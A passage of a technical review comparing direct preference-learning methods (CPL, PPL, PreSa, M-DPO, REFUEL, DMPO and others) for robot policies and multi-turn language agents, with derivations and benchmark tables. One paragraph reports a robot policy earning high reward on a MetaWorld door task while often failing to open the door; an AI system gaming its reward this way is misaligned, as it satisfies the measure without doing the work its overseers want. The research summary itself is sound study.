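| Homogeneous, dense | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| Homogeneous, sparse | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
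| Heterogeneous, dense | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Heterogeneous, sparse | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

CPL scored below P-IQL in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, all except Sweep Into with homogeneous, dense data. It did worst on Bin Picking, where its success rate with homogeneous, dense data was 22.7 per cent, compared with 62.0 per cent for P-IQL and 83.5 per cent for PPL. With heterogeneous, dense data, CPL's success rate on that task was 1.2 per cent.

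PPL had the best average on every dataset, but it beat P-IQL in only 14 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, including all those for Bin Picking, Button Press and Drawer Open. P-IQL did better on Door Open with every dataset, by 6 to 10 points. Cho and colleagues noticed that PPL earned the highest reward on that task while often failing to open the door. They attribute this to MetaWorld's hand-written reward, which a policy can evidently collect without completing the task. PPL used about 6 per cent as many parameters as P-IQL.

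### Was it the labels or the mixture?

Likelihood mismatch should make CPL perform worse when recordings come from several policies. It did perform worse, but most of its gap to P-IQL was already present on homogeneous data, where CPL trailed by 12 points with dense comparisons and 18 with sparse ones. When recordings from weaker policies were added, CPL dropped a further 17 points with dense comparisons, while P-IQL dropped 10. With sparse comparisons, both dropped 11. The weaker policies also lowered the quality of the recordings, which would hurt any method.

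Something else must therefore have changed between Hejna and colleagues' data, where CPL and PPL were about equal, and the new homogeneous data, where PPL led by 17 to 21 points. Label noise is the most obvious possible cause. Hejna and colleagues trained their oracle on the recordings as well as on its own experience, so that it would value clumsy behaviour accurately. Cho and colleagues skipped this step and acknowledge that their labels may be noisier as a result. An oracle trained on few fumbled grasps can easily misestimate how bad they are.

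Cho and colleagues also kept full episodes, whereas Hejna and colleagues' code cut off each episode after the robot succeeded, to keep successful moments from dominating the segments. Many of Cho and colleagues' segments may therefore show an arm that has already finished its task. Two such segments differ little, so the labels for those pairs could be close to random.

Cho and colleagues also used smaller networks, with two layers of 256 units where Hejna and colleagues used 512. They used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting, when they repeated the original experiments but not on the new data. Hejna and colleagues had found that dropout helped all their methods. Cho and colleagues write in an appendix that only the dataset changed, which is hard to reconcile with these settings and with their own account of the labels.

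SFT used the same labels and beat CPL in 21 of the 24 combinations, whereas CPL had won all 24 in the original experiments. This is a clue about how CPL failed. A wrong label makes SFT imitate the worse segment, but it makes CPL avoid the better one as well. Noisy labels would therefore hurt CPL more than SFT, as would anything else that makes avoiding the rejected segments harmful.

On homogeneous data, PPL did only slightly worse when it had to guess the behaviour policy using pseudo-labels. Most of its lead there therefore didn't come from knowing which policy had produced the recordings. PPL with pseudo-labels is nearly CPL with its temperature, α, doubled, so a higher α might have recovered much of CPL's lost performance. Cho and colleagues ran CPL only at α = 0.1, the value Hejna and colleagues had used for their own data.

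On heterogeneous data, by contrast, replacing the true policy labels with guesses substantially reduced performance. Because the recordings and preferences stayed the same, this is good evidence for likelihood mismatch, and the strongest in the paper. It also suggests that storing who or what produced each recording is useful when the operators differ greatly in skill.

When the learner makes its own recordings, it is easy to know which policy produced them. Cho and colleagues also tested PPL in this *online* setting, which Hejna and colleagues had left for future work. The policy started untrained, acted in the simulator, and received new comparisons every 1,000 steps. One segment in each pair came from the newest policy and the other from one of the previous 25. Across five MetaWorld tasks, PPL performed about as well as PEBBLE, a reward-model method that first explores without feedback,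 and had 9 per cent as many parameters. The results depended heavily on which segments were compared.

### Adding a safety constraint

A single preference can hide a conflict between performance and safety. For example, someone comparing two driving clips may favour the faster car even though it nearly hit a pedestrian. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* introduces PreSa, which collects both the usual comparison of how well the robot does its task and a yes-or-no label for whether each segment was safe.

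PreSa trains with the CPL (KL) loss, under the constraint that the policy's implied probability of the correct safety label must average at least δ. To calculate this probability, it gives each segment a score ψ, the sum of β log(π_θ/π_ref) over the segment's actions, and takes the average score z of all the segments. The implied probability is σ(ψ − z) that a segment is safe and σ(z − ψ) that it is unsafe. At δ = 0.95, a typical safe segment has to score about 2.9 above the average.

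To enforce this, PreSa adds a penalty to the loss. During training, the penalty's weight grows while the policy breaks the constraint and shrinks once the policy satisfies it. PreSa doesn't need a model of rewards or of costs, which are numerical measures of danger.

The paper tests PreSa on simulated robots and cars, with 10,000 labelled pairs per task. The main competitor learns separate reward and cost models, then optimises a policy against both. The table gives average scores for 17 representative tasks in three benchmark suites. A cost of up to 1 counts as safe.

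| Suite | PreSa: reward | PreSa: cost | Reward and cost models: reward | Reward and cost models: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.50 |
| BulletGym | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.71 |
| MetaDrive | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.28 |

PreSa was unsafe on three of the 17 tasks and its competitor on 12, but PreSa earned lower rewards. On SafetyGym, imitating the recordings with low true costs did better on both measures, at 0.27 and 0.63, although that requires knowing the costs.

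CPL assumes that preferences reflect regret, but the preferences in these tests came from summed rewards. The paper justifies this by noting that the optimal advantage is a reshaped version of the reward with the same best policy. The labels can still differ, since a clip can have a high total reward because it began in a good position. PreSa's results suggest that the CPL loss can be useful with such labels, at least when rewards arrive at every step.

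The threshold δ worked as intended. On a task with a rolling ball, raising it from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 1.94 to 0.09 and the reward from 0.35 to 0.19. The effect of the temperature α was less predictable. On the same task, costs were about 0.1 at α = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, but 2.8 at α = 0.6. The paper describes PreSa as robust to this setting, but the method needs careful checking because it failed at one value in the middle of the range.

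PreSa also comes with a proof that, given enough data, a policy that classifies the recorded segments correctly will probably classify new ones correctly too. The proof assumes that the new segments come from the same source as the recorded ones. A robot running its new policy visits different states, so the proof doesn't cover its behavior after deployment.

A smaller test with human raters used two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. For comparison, CPL learned from overall preferences that accounted for both progress and safety.

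| Share of safe drives | CPL | PreSa | Reward and cost models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 80% | 87% | 70% |
| U-turn | 73% | 83% | 55% |

Raters judged 30 drives per method and task without knowing which method produced them. PreSa had five more safe drives out of 60 than CPL, a difference that could easily be chance. PreSa also received more information about each clip. CPL's lead over the method with reward and cost models is larger, and CPL achieved it with only one kind of label.

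### Larger policies and physical robots

The policies described so far were small networks that output a single bell curve over actions. Many newer robot policies are generative models, which can represent several ways of doing a task. Diffusion policies, for example, start from random noise and refine it into a sequence of movements.

*Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) uses the CPL (KL) loss to improve such policies without human labels. The method starts with a few expert demonstrations and many recordings of the trained policy acting on its own. A program compares camera images to measure how far each recording has progressed through the stages of a demonstration in the right order. A segment's score is the progress at its end minus the progress at its start, and the segment with the higher score is preferred.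 If the demonstrations show different strategies, the program scores each segment against the demonstration it matches best.

This scoring rule fits CPL well because progress takes the place of value in the simplified regret formula, so a segment gets no credit for beginning near the goal. Luu and colleagues report that their method beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning on simulated manipulation tasks, with both diffusion policies and a related type called flow matching. But its labels can be no better than the demonstrations, so a faster route that looks unlike any of them would score badly.

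Vision-language-action models, which are larger still, take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *STARE-VLA* (2025) describes trajectory-wise preference optimisation (TPO), which compares a successful attempt with a failed one under the same instruction, using log-ratios to a reference policy over the full trajectory. This is close to CPL (KL) with whole trajectories as segments. *STARE-VLA* argues that such a comparison doesn't show which stage of a long task went wrong and ignores differences between partly successful attempts. Its own method compares individual stages. CPL's shorter segments reduce the first problem, but the comparison still doesn't show which part of a segment went wrong.

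Published tests on these models show mixed results for direct preference methods. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from OpenVLA, an open model that succeeded 40.5 per cent of the time on four simulated tasks. A person steps in when the robot is about to fail, and the timing determines which actions count as good or bad. Further imitation training on recordings of these attempts didn't improve the model. Among the methods that learned from preferences, DPO was the weakest, and TPO was unstable because it used randomly chosen pairs.

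None of these experiments tests CPL on a physical robot. The nearest evidence comes from *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which compares other preference methods on four real tasks: setting a table, plating toast, folding shorts and placing a cube in a bowl. Imitation succeeded 31 per cent of the time. Learning from a single preference per pair succeeded 33 or 34 per cent of the time, depending on how the paper matched the amount of feedback. A method that learned several reward dimensions reached 75 per cent, and users could choose which dimension the robot should pursue. On the toast task, this method succeeded 70 per cent of the time, while the single-preference policies succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time. CPL also learns from one overall choice per pair, so it may face the same limit on real tasks where people care about several things.

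## How are direct preference methods used for language models that act over several turns?

Like a robot, a language model that calls tools or talks with a user has to deal with events between its actions that it doesn't control. Each action is a whole message, such as a piece of code or a reply, and the state is the transcript so far. After each action, the tool's output or the user's reply is added to the transcript, and the model's next action depends on it.

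### Which text counts in the loss

Suppose a user asks a model with access to a Python interpreter how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 7.

| Text in the transcript | Source | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| The question | User | No |
| "I'll count them": `print(sum(n % 3 == 0 or n % 7 == 0 for n in range(1, 1001)))` | Model | Yes |
| `428` | Interpreter | No |
| "There are 428 such numbers." | Model | Yes |

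Training *masks* the text that the model didn't write, leaving the probability of that text out of the loss. The model still reads the masked text, and the probability of its final sentence depends on the 428 above it.

The interpreter's output is masked because the interpreter runs code the same way whichever policy wrote it. The true probabilities of its output are therefore the same under π_θ and π_ref, and they cancel in the ratio. But a language model also assigns its own probabilities to that output, and training changes them. Without a mask, these probabilities enter the loss as if the output were the model's own action.

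For example, a rejected transcript may contain a 200-token error message. If training lowers the log-probability of each of those tokens by 0.1, then at α = 0.1 the modelled preference rises from 50 to 88 per cent. The loss falls even though the code the model writes has not changed.

### M-DPO and the luck of the reply

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) derived a loss for this setting, multi-turn DPO (M-DPO), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*. A trajectory has H actions and a single score u at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The policy should maximise the expected score minus the usual penalty at every turn for departing from the reference policy.

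They solve the problem from the last turn backwards. Once the final state s_H is known, the last action is an ordinary single-step problem, so the best policy is proportional to π_ref exp(u/α). This also gives V*(s_H), the value of reaching that state. One turn earlier, the interpreter hasn't replied yet, so the value of an action is an average over the possible replies:

Q*(s_h,a_h) = E[V*(s_{h+1})].

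The best policy at that turn has the same form, with Q* in place of u, and the argument repeats until it reaches the first turn. Adding up all the turns gives the identity for sequences from earlier, with one reward at the end:

u = Σ α log( π*(a_h|s_h) / π_ref(a_h|s_h) ) + V*(s₁) + Σ [ V*(s_{h+1}) − E[V*(s_{h+1})] ].

V*(s₁) cancels because both trajectories answer the same prompt. The last sum, which covers every turn except the final one, is the luck term, and the luck here comes from the replies. Xiong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 90 per cent, the size of this term is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the values at each turn.

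If the transcript and the action together determine the reply, the luck term is zero and the loss is exact:

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( Σ₊ α log( π_θ(a_h|s_h) / π_ref(a_h|s_h) ) − Σ₋ α log( π_θ(a_h|s_h) / π_ref(a_h|s_h) ) ) ].

The sums run only over the model's own actions, so masking follows from the derivation. A code interpreter usually meets the condition, but not when the program draws random numbers or reads the clock. A human user doesn't meet it, because one person may answer a question helpfully and another may not answer it at all. Xiong and colleagues say the loss is biased in such conversations. They suggest training a value network to estimate the luck term and subtracting the estimate inside the loss, but they left this for future work.

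### What masking achieved in mathematics

Xiong and colleagues tested M-DPO on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models first learned by imitation to solve problems with a Python interpreter. Training used 60,000 problems derived from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a harder collection that includes algebra, geometry and calculus. In each of three rounds, they collected 30 attempts at each problem, 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous one. A program checked the final answers and paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one, which gave 15,000 to 20,000 pairs per round.

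The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, first on GSM8K and then on MATH. "Unmasked DPO" treats the whole transcript, including the interpreter's output, as one answer.

| Model | Imitation | Unmasked DPO | M-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma 1.1 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
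| Gemma 2 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

M-DPO beat unmasked DPO in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points, though some of these gaps are small for test sets of 1,319 and 5,000 problems. The choice of reference policy mattered more. M-DPO normally replaced the reference policy with the latest policy after each round. When Xiong and colleagues kept the original reference policy throughout, Gemma 1.1 solved only 79.9 and 48.0 per cent of the problems in the two test sets, less than with unmasked DPO.

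Adding an imitation term on the preferred answers lowered Gemma 1.1's scores to 81.7 and 49.5, although such a term had prevented harmful likelihood displacement in other work on DPO. The term helped only when the model had barely learned the task by imitation beforehand. With more than 16 attempts per problem, models with and without preference training solved about the same share of problems. M-DPO made correct solutions more frequent, but there is little sign that it enabled models to solve problems they couldn't solve before.

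### The same loss as CPL (KL), with a different assumption

M-DPO's loss is identical to that of CPL (KL) when there is no discounting and no extra weight λ on the rejected segment. However, M-DPO assumes that a preference reflects how the trajectory turned out, while CPL assumes that it reflects the quality of the decisions. Both assumptions predict the same choices when there is one prompt, a deterministic interpreter and complete trajectories, but not when there is a human user.

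Suppose a support assistant can either suggest restarting a router, which is always worth 3, or ask the user to run a test. Four users in ten run the test, and the resulting repair is worth 10. The others give up, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 4 on average, but it leads to the worse outcome in most comparisons, like the delivery robot's risky route.

If α is 1 and the reference policy asks half the time, labels based on outcomes produce a policy that asks 43 per cent of the time, while labels based on the decision alone produce the best policy, which asks 73 per cent of the time.

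When users are unpredictable, whether the loss is right depends on who or what supplies the labels. A program that records only success or failure bases its labels on outcomes. Human raters could look past the outcome, but developers can't rely on instructions to make them do so. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' delivery game, asking people which path showed better decision-making didn't bring their choices closer to the regret model.

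### REFUEL averages over the user's replies

Another remedy is to learn from the size of the difference between two outcomes, which a preference label discards. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, do this with a method called REFUEL. The current policy π_t talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. It then writes two alternative replies, y and y′, and the conversation continues to its end from each. A reward model scores the two complete conversations as r and r′, and training minimises the square of

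α log( π(y|s) / π_t(y|s) ) − α log( π(y′|s) / π_t(y′|s) ) − (r − r′).

The normalising term cancels because both replies follow the same conversation s. Each score still depends partly on luck, but the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average score, in which the luck averages out. In the router example, asking scores 1 more than restarting on average. If the starting policy does each equally often, one exact update at α = 1 therefore produces the correct policy, which asks 73 per cent of the time.

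In longer conversations, r and r′ measure the outcome when the current policy, rather than the best one, continues the conversation. REFUEL therefore repeats the procedure with each new policy. This also lets the model train on conversations it would actually have, because a model trained only on recorded ones never learns to recover from its own earlier replies. REFUEL doesn't need a separate value network, but it does need numerical scores from a reward model, so it isn't strictly a direct preference method.

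Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 70B simulating the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's conversations with those of the original 8B model on 500 test prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model at the first turn, at the fifth turn and on average over all five turns.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the last turn of recorded conversations | 51.2 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
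| DPO on any turn of recorded conversations, played to the end | 57.4 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| DPO on the last turn of the model's own conversations | 56.8 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without this training | 70.4 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Training on its own conversations improved the model a great deal, even with DPO. REFUEL was the only method in the table whose advantage grew by the fifth turn. At that turn it also beat the much larger model, but by a margin close to the sampling error. The experiment doesn't show how much the squared loss contributed, because Gao and colleagues didn't include a version of DPO that also trains on every turn of the model's own conversations. A language model played the user, so the user's replies may have varied less than those of real people.

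### Learning from failed attempts

When an agent works on a website or in a simulated house, its success at a task can often be checked automatically. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) uses this to create comparisons without raters. Its method, exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), first trains a model to imitate expert trajectories. The model then attempts the same tasks, and the environment scores each attempt. When the expert and the model receive different scores, their trajectories form a pair, and the higher-scoring one is preferred. Training applies the DPO loss to the actions in each trajectory and masks the environment's text. The cycle can then repeat with new attempts.

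ETO used this masked loss before M-DPO did, but Song and colleagues derived it by treating the trajectory as a single answer. M-DPO's derivation shows that this shortcut is valid when the environment is deterministic.

ETO was tested with Llama 2 7B on WebShop, a simulated shopping site; ScienceWorld, a text world for simple experiments; and ALFWorld, a text version of household tasks. The table gives average rewards out of 100. "New" tasks differ from those in training, for example by asking the model to boil lead instead of water.

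| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating experts | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Also imitating its own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

The comparison with the second row suggests that the model learned something from the failures that it did not learn from further successes. But on WebShop and ScienceWorld, performance began to fall in the third round, and on ALFWorld the model was already worse after the second round than with imitation alone. Song and colleagues think the model overfitted because the expert trajectories and tasks stayed the same in every round.

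ETO also depends on expert trajectories. When Song and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and trained the model only on comparisons between its own attempts on WebShop, the average reward fell from 17.9 for the untrained model to 12.5. When the model first learned to imitate its own best attempts, adding ETO raised the reward from 48.4 to 51.2.

### Does the normalising term really fail to cancel?

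Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, argue that the DPO loss is unsuitable for multi-turn tasks. They write the best policy as the reference policy times exp(r(s,a)/α), divided by a normalising term Z(s). Solving for the reward gives an α log Z(s) term at every step. Two trajectories pass through different states after their first actions, so these terms don't cancel when the trajectories are compared.

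This argument conflicts with the derivation of M-DPO because Shi and colleagues put the immediate reward r in the exponent, whereas the best policy for a sequential problem has Q* there. With Q*, α log Z(s) is the optimal value V*(s). In a deterministic environment, the intermediate values then cancel within each trajectory, as they do for M-DPO, before any comparison between trajectories. This holds with discounting too. The obstacle to using DPO over several turns is therefore randomness in the replies, not the normalising term.

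Their method, DMPO, replaces the constraint on the policy with one on *state-action occupancy*. The occupancy d^π(s,a) is the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that policy π spends taking action a in state s. The penalty is now the divergence between the occupancies of the new policy and the reference policy, and the formal solution is

d*(s,a) = d_ref(s,a) exp(r(s,a)/α) / Z.

Z is now the same for all states, but α log Z still enters the total reward once per step, so it contributes more to longer trajectories. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each trajectory's total reward by its discounted length. Both trajectories then contain α log Z exactly once, so it cancels in the difference between them.

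To turn occupancies into action probabilities, they use the fact that the state contains the whole transcript. Only one path leads to each state, so the ratio of occupancies at a given step is the product of the policy ratios for all the actions up to then. Early actions enter many of these products and late actions enter few. The result is the DPO loss with a weight on each action, which for step t of T, counting from zero, is

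φ(t,T) = (γᵗ − γᵀ) / (1 − γᵀ).

In a trajectory of four actions, DMPO gives the actions weights of 1, 0.47, 0.20 and 0.07 at γ = 0.5, and 1, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 at γ = 0.99. Because the weights still decline when there is almost no discounting, DMPO doesn't reduce to M-DPO as γ approaches 1.

The new formula often gives an occupancy d* that no policy can have. Suppose a task takes two steps, and the reference policy chooses each of two first actions half the time. One action leads to success, which earns a reward of 1 at the second step, and the other leads to failure. At α = 1, the formula leaves the two first actions equally frequent, since neither earns an immediate reward, but it makes the successful second step 2.7 times as frequent as the failed one. That is impossible, because each first action leads to exactly one of the two second steps. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum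 may be unattainable and call their loss a good approximation.

DMPO is therefore easier to defend as a practical way to weight actions than as the correct loss for several turns. Shi and colleagues compared it with DPO on ETO's three tasks. They used expert trajectories as the preferred ones and the model's own trajectories as the rejected ones, including some with repeated actions or meaningless words.

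| Average reward | Llama 2 7B, DPO | Llama 2 7B, DMPO | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.1 | 66.6 | 63.7 | 64.3 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 60.1 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| ScienceWorld, new | 57.6 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| ALFWorld, familiar | 47.4 | 43.3 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| ALFWorld, new | 54.0 | 55.0 | 88.3 | 88.8 |

DMPO scored higher in eight of the ten comparisons, mostly by a point or two, but it also had an extra setting, γ, which Shi and colleagues tuned. Its advantage was clearer when they varied the length of the rejected trajectories. DPO's performance dropped quickly as these grew longer, while DMPO's held up. A long rejected trajectory adds many terms to an unweighted sum, and DMPO limits their influence.

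With the noisy trajectories removed, Llama 2 trained with DMPO scored 70.1 on WebShop and 72.4 and 61.7 on the two ScienceWorld tests. ETO scored 69.8, 68.5 and 61.1 in the DMPO paper's own run. But Song and colleagues had reported ScienceWorld scores of 73.8 and 65.0 for ETO, both higher than DMPO's, so DMPO's lead there may come from a weaker baseline.

### Teaching an assistant when to ask

An assistant asked to book a flight has to ask for the date if the user didn't give one, and decline if none of its tools can book flights. In *DiaTool-DPO*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) train models to make these decisions. They started with existing tool-use conversations. In some, they had ChatGPT remove details from the request and add the necessary follow-up questions. In others, they removed the required tool. They then created comparisons by pairing a suitable conversation for each request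 with an unsuitable one. For example, when a request is incomplete, the rejected conversation calls the tool immediately with invented details. This produced 16,794 pairs without human labels.

The user's messages differ between the two conversations, and training masks them. M-DPO's condition doesn't hold because a user's reply isn't deterministic. But the labels depend on whether the assistant took the right kind of action, not on how the user reacted. In that respect, the labels are closer to CPL's assumption about decisions than to M-DPO's assumption about outcomes.

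Jung and colleagues start from DMPO's loss. In their data, the preferred conversation is always longer when the model should learn to ask and always shorter when it should learn to decline, so they divide the weights by their sum to remove the remaining effect of length. They also subtract a fixed margin, which makes the model separate the two conversations more clearly. The table gives the percentage of correct responses on a Korean benchmark, with Llama 3 8B as the base model.

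| Training | Calls the right tool | Asks for missing details | Declines when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 84.3 | 63.9 | 82.6 |
| Further imitation of the preferred conversations | 45.7 | 80.6 | 91.3 |
| Masked DPO, unweighted | 85.7 | 80.6 | 87.0 |
| DiaTool-DPO | 85.7 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o, for reference | 91.4 | 97.2 | 100 |

Imitation taught the model to ask questions but made its tool calls much worse, probably because nothing in the training showed it when *not* to ask. Training on comparisons avoided this problem. DMPO's weights alone lowered the score for missing details from 80.6 to 77.8 and left the other two scores unchanged. Jung and colleagues suggest that early actions matter less on this benchmark because it scores each turn separately, so mistakes can't build up.

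The results come from a single run, and the scores are consistent with test sets of only 36 cases for missing details and 23 for declining. If the sets are that small, the improvement in declining over the imitation-only model is two cases. With another 8-billion-parameter model, the score for declining fell from 91.3 to 82.6.

### Comparing one decision at a time

*Trial and Error* points out that ETO treats a failed attempt as wrong from its first action, even if the mistake came much later. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes trajectory-level DPO as stable but coarse. Several methods from 2026 instead compare two actions that follow the same transcript.

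*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) builds a preference pair at each step of an expert trajectory, with the expert's action as the preferred one. To find the rejected action, it samples four actions from the model being trained, discards any that are equivalent to the expert's action, and takes the most probable of the rest. The method never carries out the rejected action, so it needs neither a live environment nor a reward model.

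This is close to CPL (KL) with segments of one step. Both actions start from the same state, so the start value cancels, and no reply from a user or tool enters the comparison. Randomness in the user's replies therefore causes no bias, as long as the expert's action is better. That assumption can fail when several actions are equally good, such as two polite ways of asking for an order number.

In the retail tasks of τ-bench, a model has to help a customer over many turns while using tools. A 9-billion-parameter model succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time after imitation and 41.4 per cent after Agentic-DPO. GRPO, which trains a model by having it act in the environment, reached 40.0 per cent. On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, a 2-billion-parameter model improved from 57.1 to 90.9 per cent.

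Song and colleagues had tried a similar step-by-step version of ETO on WebShop, and the average reward collapsed to 8.3. With a lower learning rate and a higher α, it recovered to 62.8, still slightly below imitation. They judged each action by the final reward of one attempt, which is a noisy measure of a single step. Agentic-DPO relies on the expert instead. Because preference training on action text is otherwise unstable, Chen and Yuille also added an imitation term and showed the model the same choice in several formats, so that it learns the decision and not the style of the text.

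Another approach is to find the point where a good and a bad attempt diverge and train on the two actions taken there. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, used 161 such points. On 375 customer-service tasks from tau2-bench, the average reward was 0.304 for the original model, 0.338 with ToolGraph, a guide to which tool usually comes next, and 0.355 when DPO was added. The gain from DPO is weak evidence for the training itself, because it is equivalent to about six additional successes and came after Tang had evaluated 16 DPO configurations. The method is also meant for improvement within one benchmark.

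*Davinci-Tool* (2026) uses environments that can return to an earlier state. It plays both alternatives out to the end and labels the decisions by their results, which gave 1,150 pairs. This avoids assuming that an expert is always right, but luck can again affect the labels if the environment is random.

### Where the comparisons come from

When Hejna and colleagues introduced CPL in 2023, they knew of no multi-step preference datasets for language models. Researchers have since built such datasets, mostly without asking people for preferences.

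| Method | What forms a pair | What decides the preference |
|---|---|---|
| M-DPO | Two of the model's own solutions | A check of the final answer |
| ETO | An expert's trajectory and the model's | The environment's score |
| DMPO | An expert's trajectory and the model's | The expert's counts as better |
| REFUEL | Two continuations of one conversation | Scores from a reward model |
| DiaTool-DPO | A suitable and an unsuitable conversation | Rules for each type of request |
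| Agentic-DPO | An expert's action and the model's | The expert's counts as better |

Shani and colleagues' *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) also used a model, Gemini, to judge its conversations between a teacher and a student. Automatic labels are cheap and work well where success is easy to check, as in mathematics. They don't show how people would compare two long conversations with an assistant, or whether they would judge the assistant by its decisions or by the result.

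## What is gained and lost by dropping the reward model?

A direct method can use the same comparisons as a reward-model method but learns fewer functions, which saves computation and tuning. However, a learned reward has uses beyond training one policy, and it may be easier to learn than the policy.

### From four functions to one

CPL learns only a policy, while P-IQL, the reward-model baseline in the robot experiments, also learns a reward and the value functions Q and V. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, removed only the reward network.

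| Method | Learns | Assumes that raters compare |
|---|---|---|
| P-IQL | Reward, Q, V, policy | Total reward |
| Inverse preference learning (IPL) | Q, V, policy | Total reward |
| CPL | Policy | Quality of decisions |

IPL works because Q already contains the reward. Q(s,a) is the reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, so

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)].

In the earlier gripper example, aligning has a Q of 9 and leads to a state worth 10, so its reward must be −1. Grabbing has a Q of 4 and ends the attempt, so its reward is 4. For a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so a second network for the rewards would be redundant.

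Training alternates between two updates. The first adjusts Q so that its implied rewards, summed over each segment, predict the raters' choices. The second uses an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm to move V towards the value of the best policy. The final policy imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose Q is high relative to V.

IPL also penalises the square of the implied rewards. Adding a positive constant to every reward raises Q without changing the predicted choices, so Q could grow indefinitely without a penalty. On one set of recordings of the Hopper robot, removing the penalty cut the score from 74 to 10. Hejna and Sadigh prove that IPL reaches the best policy for the reward that minimises the penalised loss, provided that this reward is unique and the underlying algorithm finds optimal policies. In a single-step problem, IPL reduces to DPO.

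On eight datasets with human preferences, IPL scored 79.2 on average, and a reward-model baseline that used the same reinforcement learning algorithm scored 83.7. Two of the eight datasets account for the whole difference. IPL's results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8, compared with 8.2 for the baseline.

Removing the reward network reduced the number of parameters by only a fifth. CPL needed less than a quarter of P-IQL's parameters in the experiments with images because it also drops the value functions. The value functions are also harder to train than the reward network, since each estimate of V depends on other estimates of V. IPL still has to learn V, and training is harder still because its implied rewards change whenever V does. Its performance often peaked before training ended.

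Dropping the reward model also leaves less to tune. Hejna and Sadigh found that training a reward model for too few or too many steps made the policy worse. Choosing the right number usually requires a held-out set of comparisons, which takes human time to collect. IPL replaces these choices with the strength of one penalty, and its exact value hardly mattered on a drawer-opening task. CPL still needs a temperature, a weight for rejected segments and a time to stop training.

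### Scoring attempts that nobody has compared

A reward model can score behaviour that no rater has seen, so a policy can keep learning from new attempts without new labels. DPO can't do this by itself because, as *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) points out, it learns only from the two answers recorded for each prompt.

The reward model learns people's preferences only from the original comparisons, so its scores for new behaviour add no information about what people want, and it isn't obvious that they should help. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tested whether they help anyway, using Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained a policy with DPO and a separate reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same network. They then sampled 25 summaries per post from the DPO policy, ranked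 them with the reward model, and ran DPO again on the best and worst.

The second round improved the policy without any new human input, and it helped more than a second pass over the original comparisons. Starting the sampling from the model trained only by imitation beat ordinary DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points, whatever share of the comparisons was used. Both methods used DPO as the training algorithm, so the gap can't come from a difference between DPO and PPO.

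Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, also concludes from controlled experiments that a separate preference model is a key reason repeated rounds of DPO beat a single round. Zhang's method, DP3O, first trains such a model and then distils it into the policy offline. DP3O performed about as well as repeated DPO and took about 42 per cent less training time.

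A direct method can therefore recover much of this loss by adding a preference predictor. When Hejna and colleagues had only a few hundred human comparisons, they used one to label many more pairs for CPL, but the predictor is still a second network to train. The alternative is to ask people for new comparisons as the policy improves, as Cho and colleagues simulated in their online version of PPL.

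Automatic checks of success, unlike reward models, aren't learned from preferences. A program that compares answers with a known solution can check any number of new attempts, and M-DPO and ETO use the results to make new preference pairs. Where such a check exists, a direct method doesn't need a learned model to evaluate attempts.

### Inspecting, reusing and combining rewards

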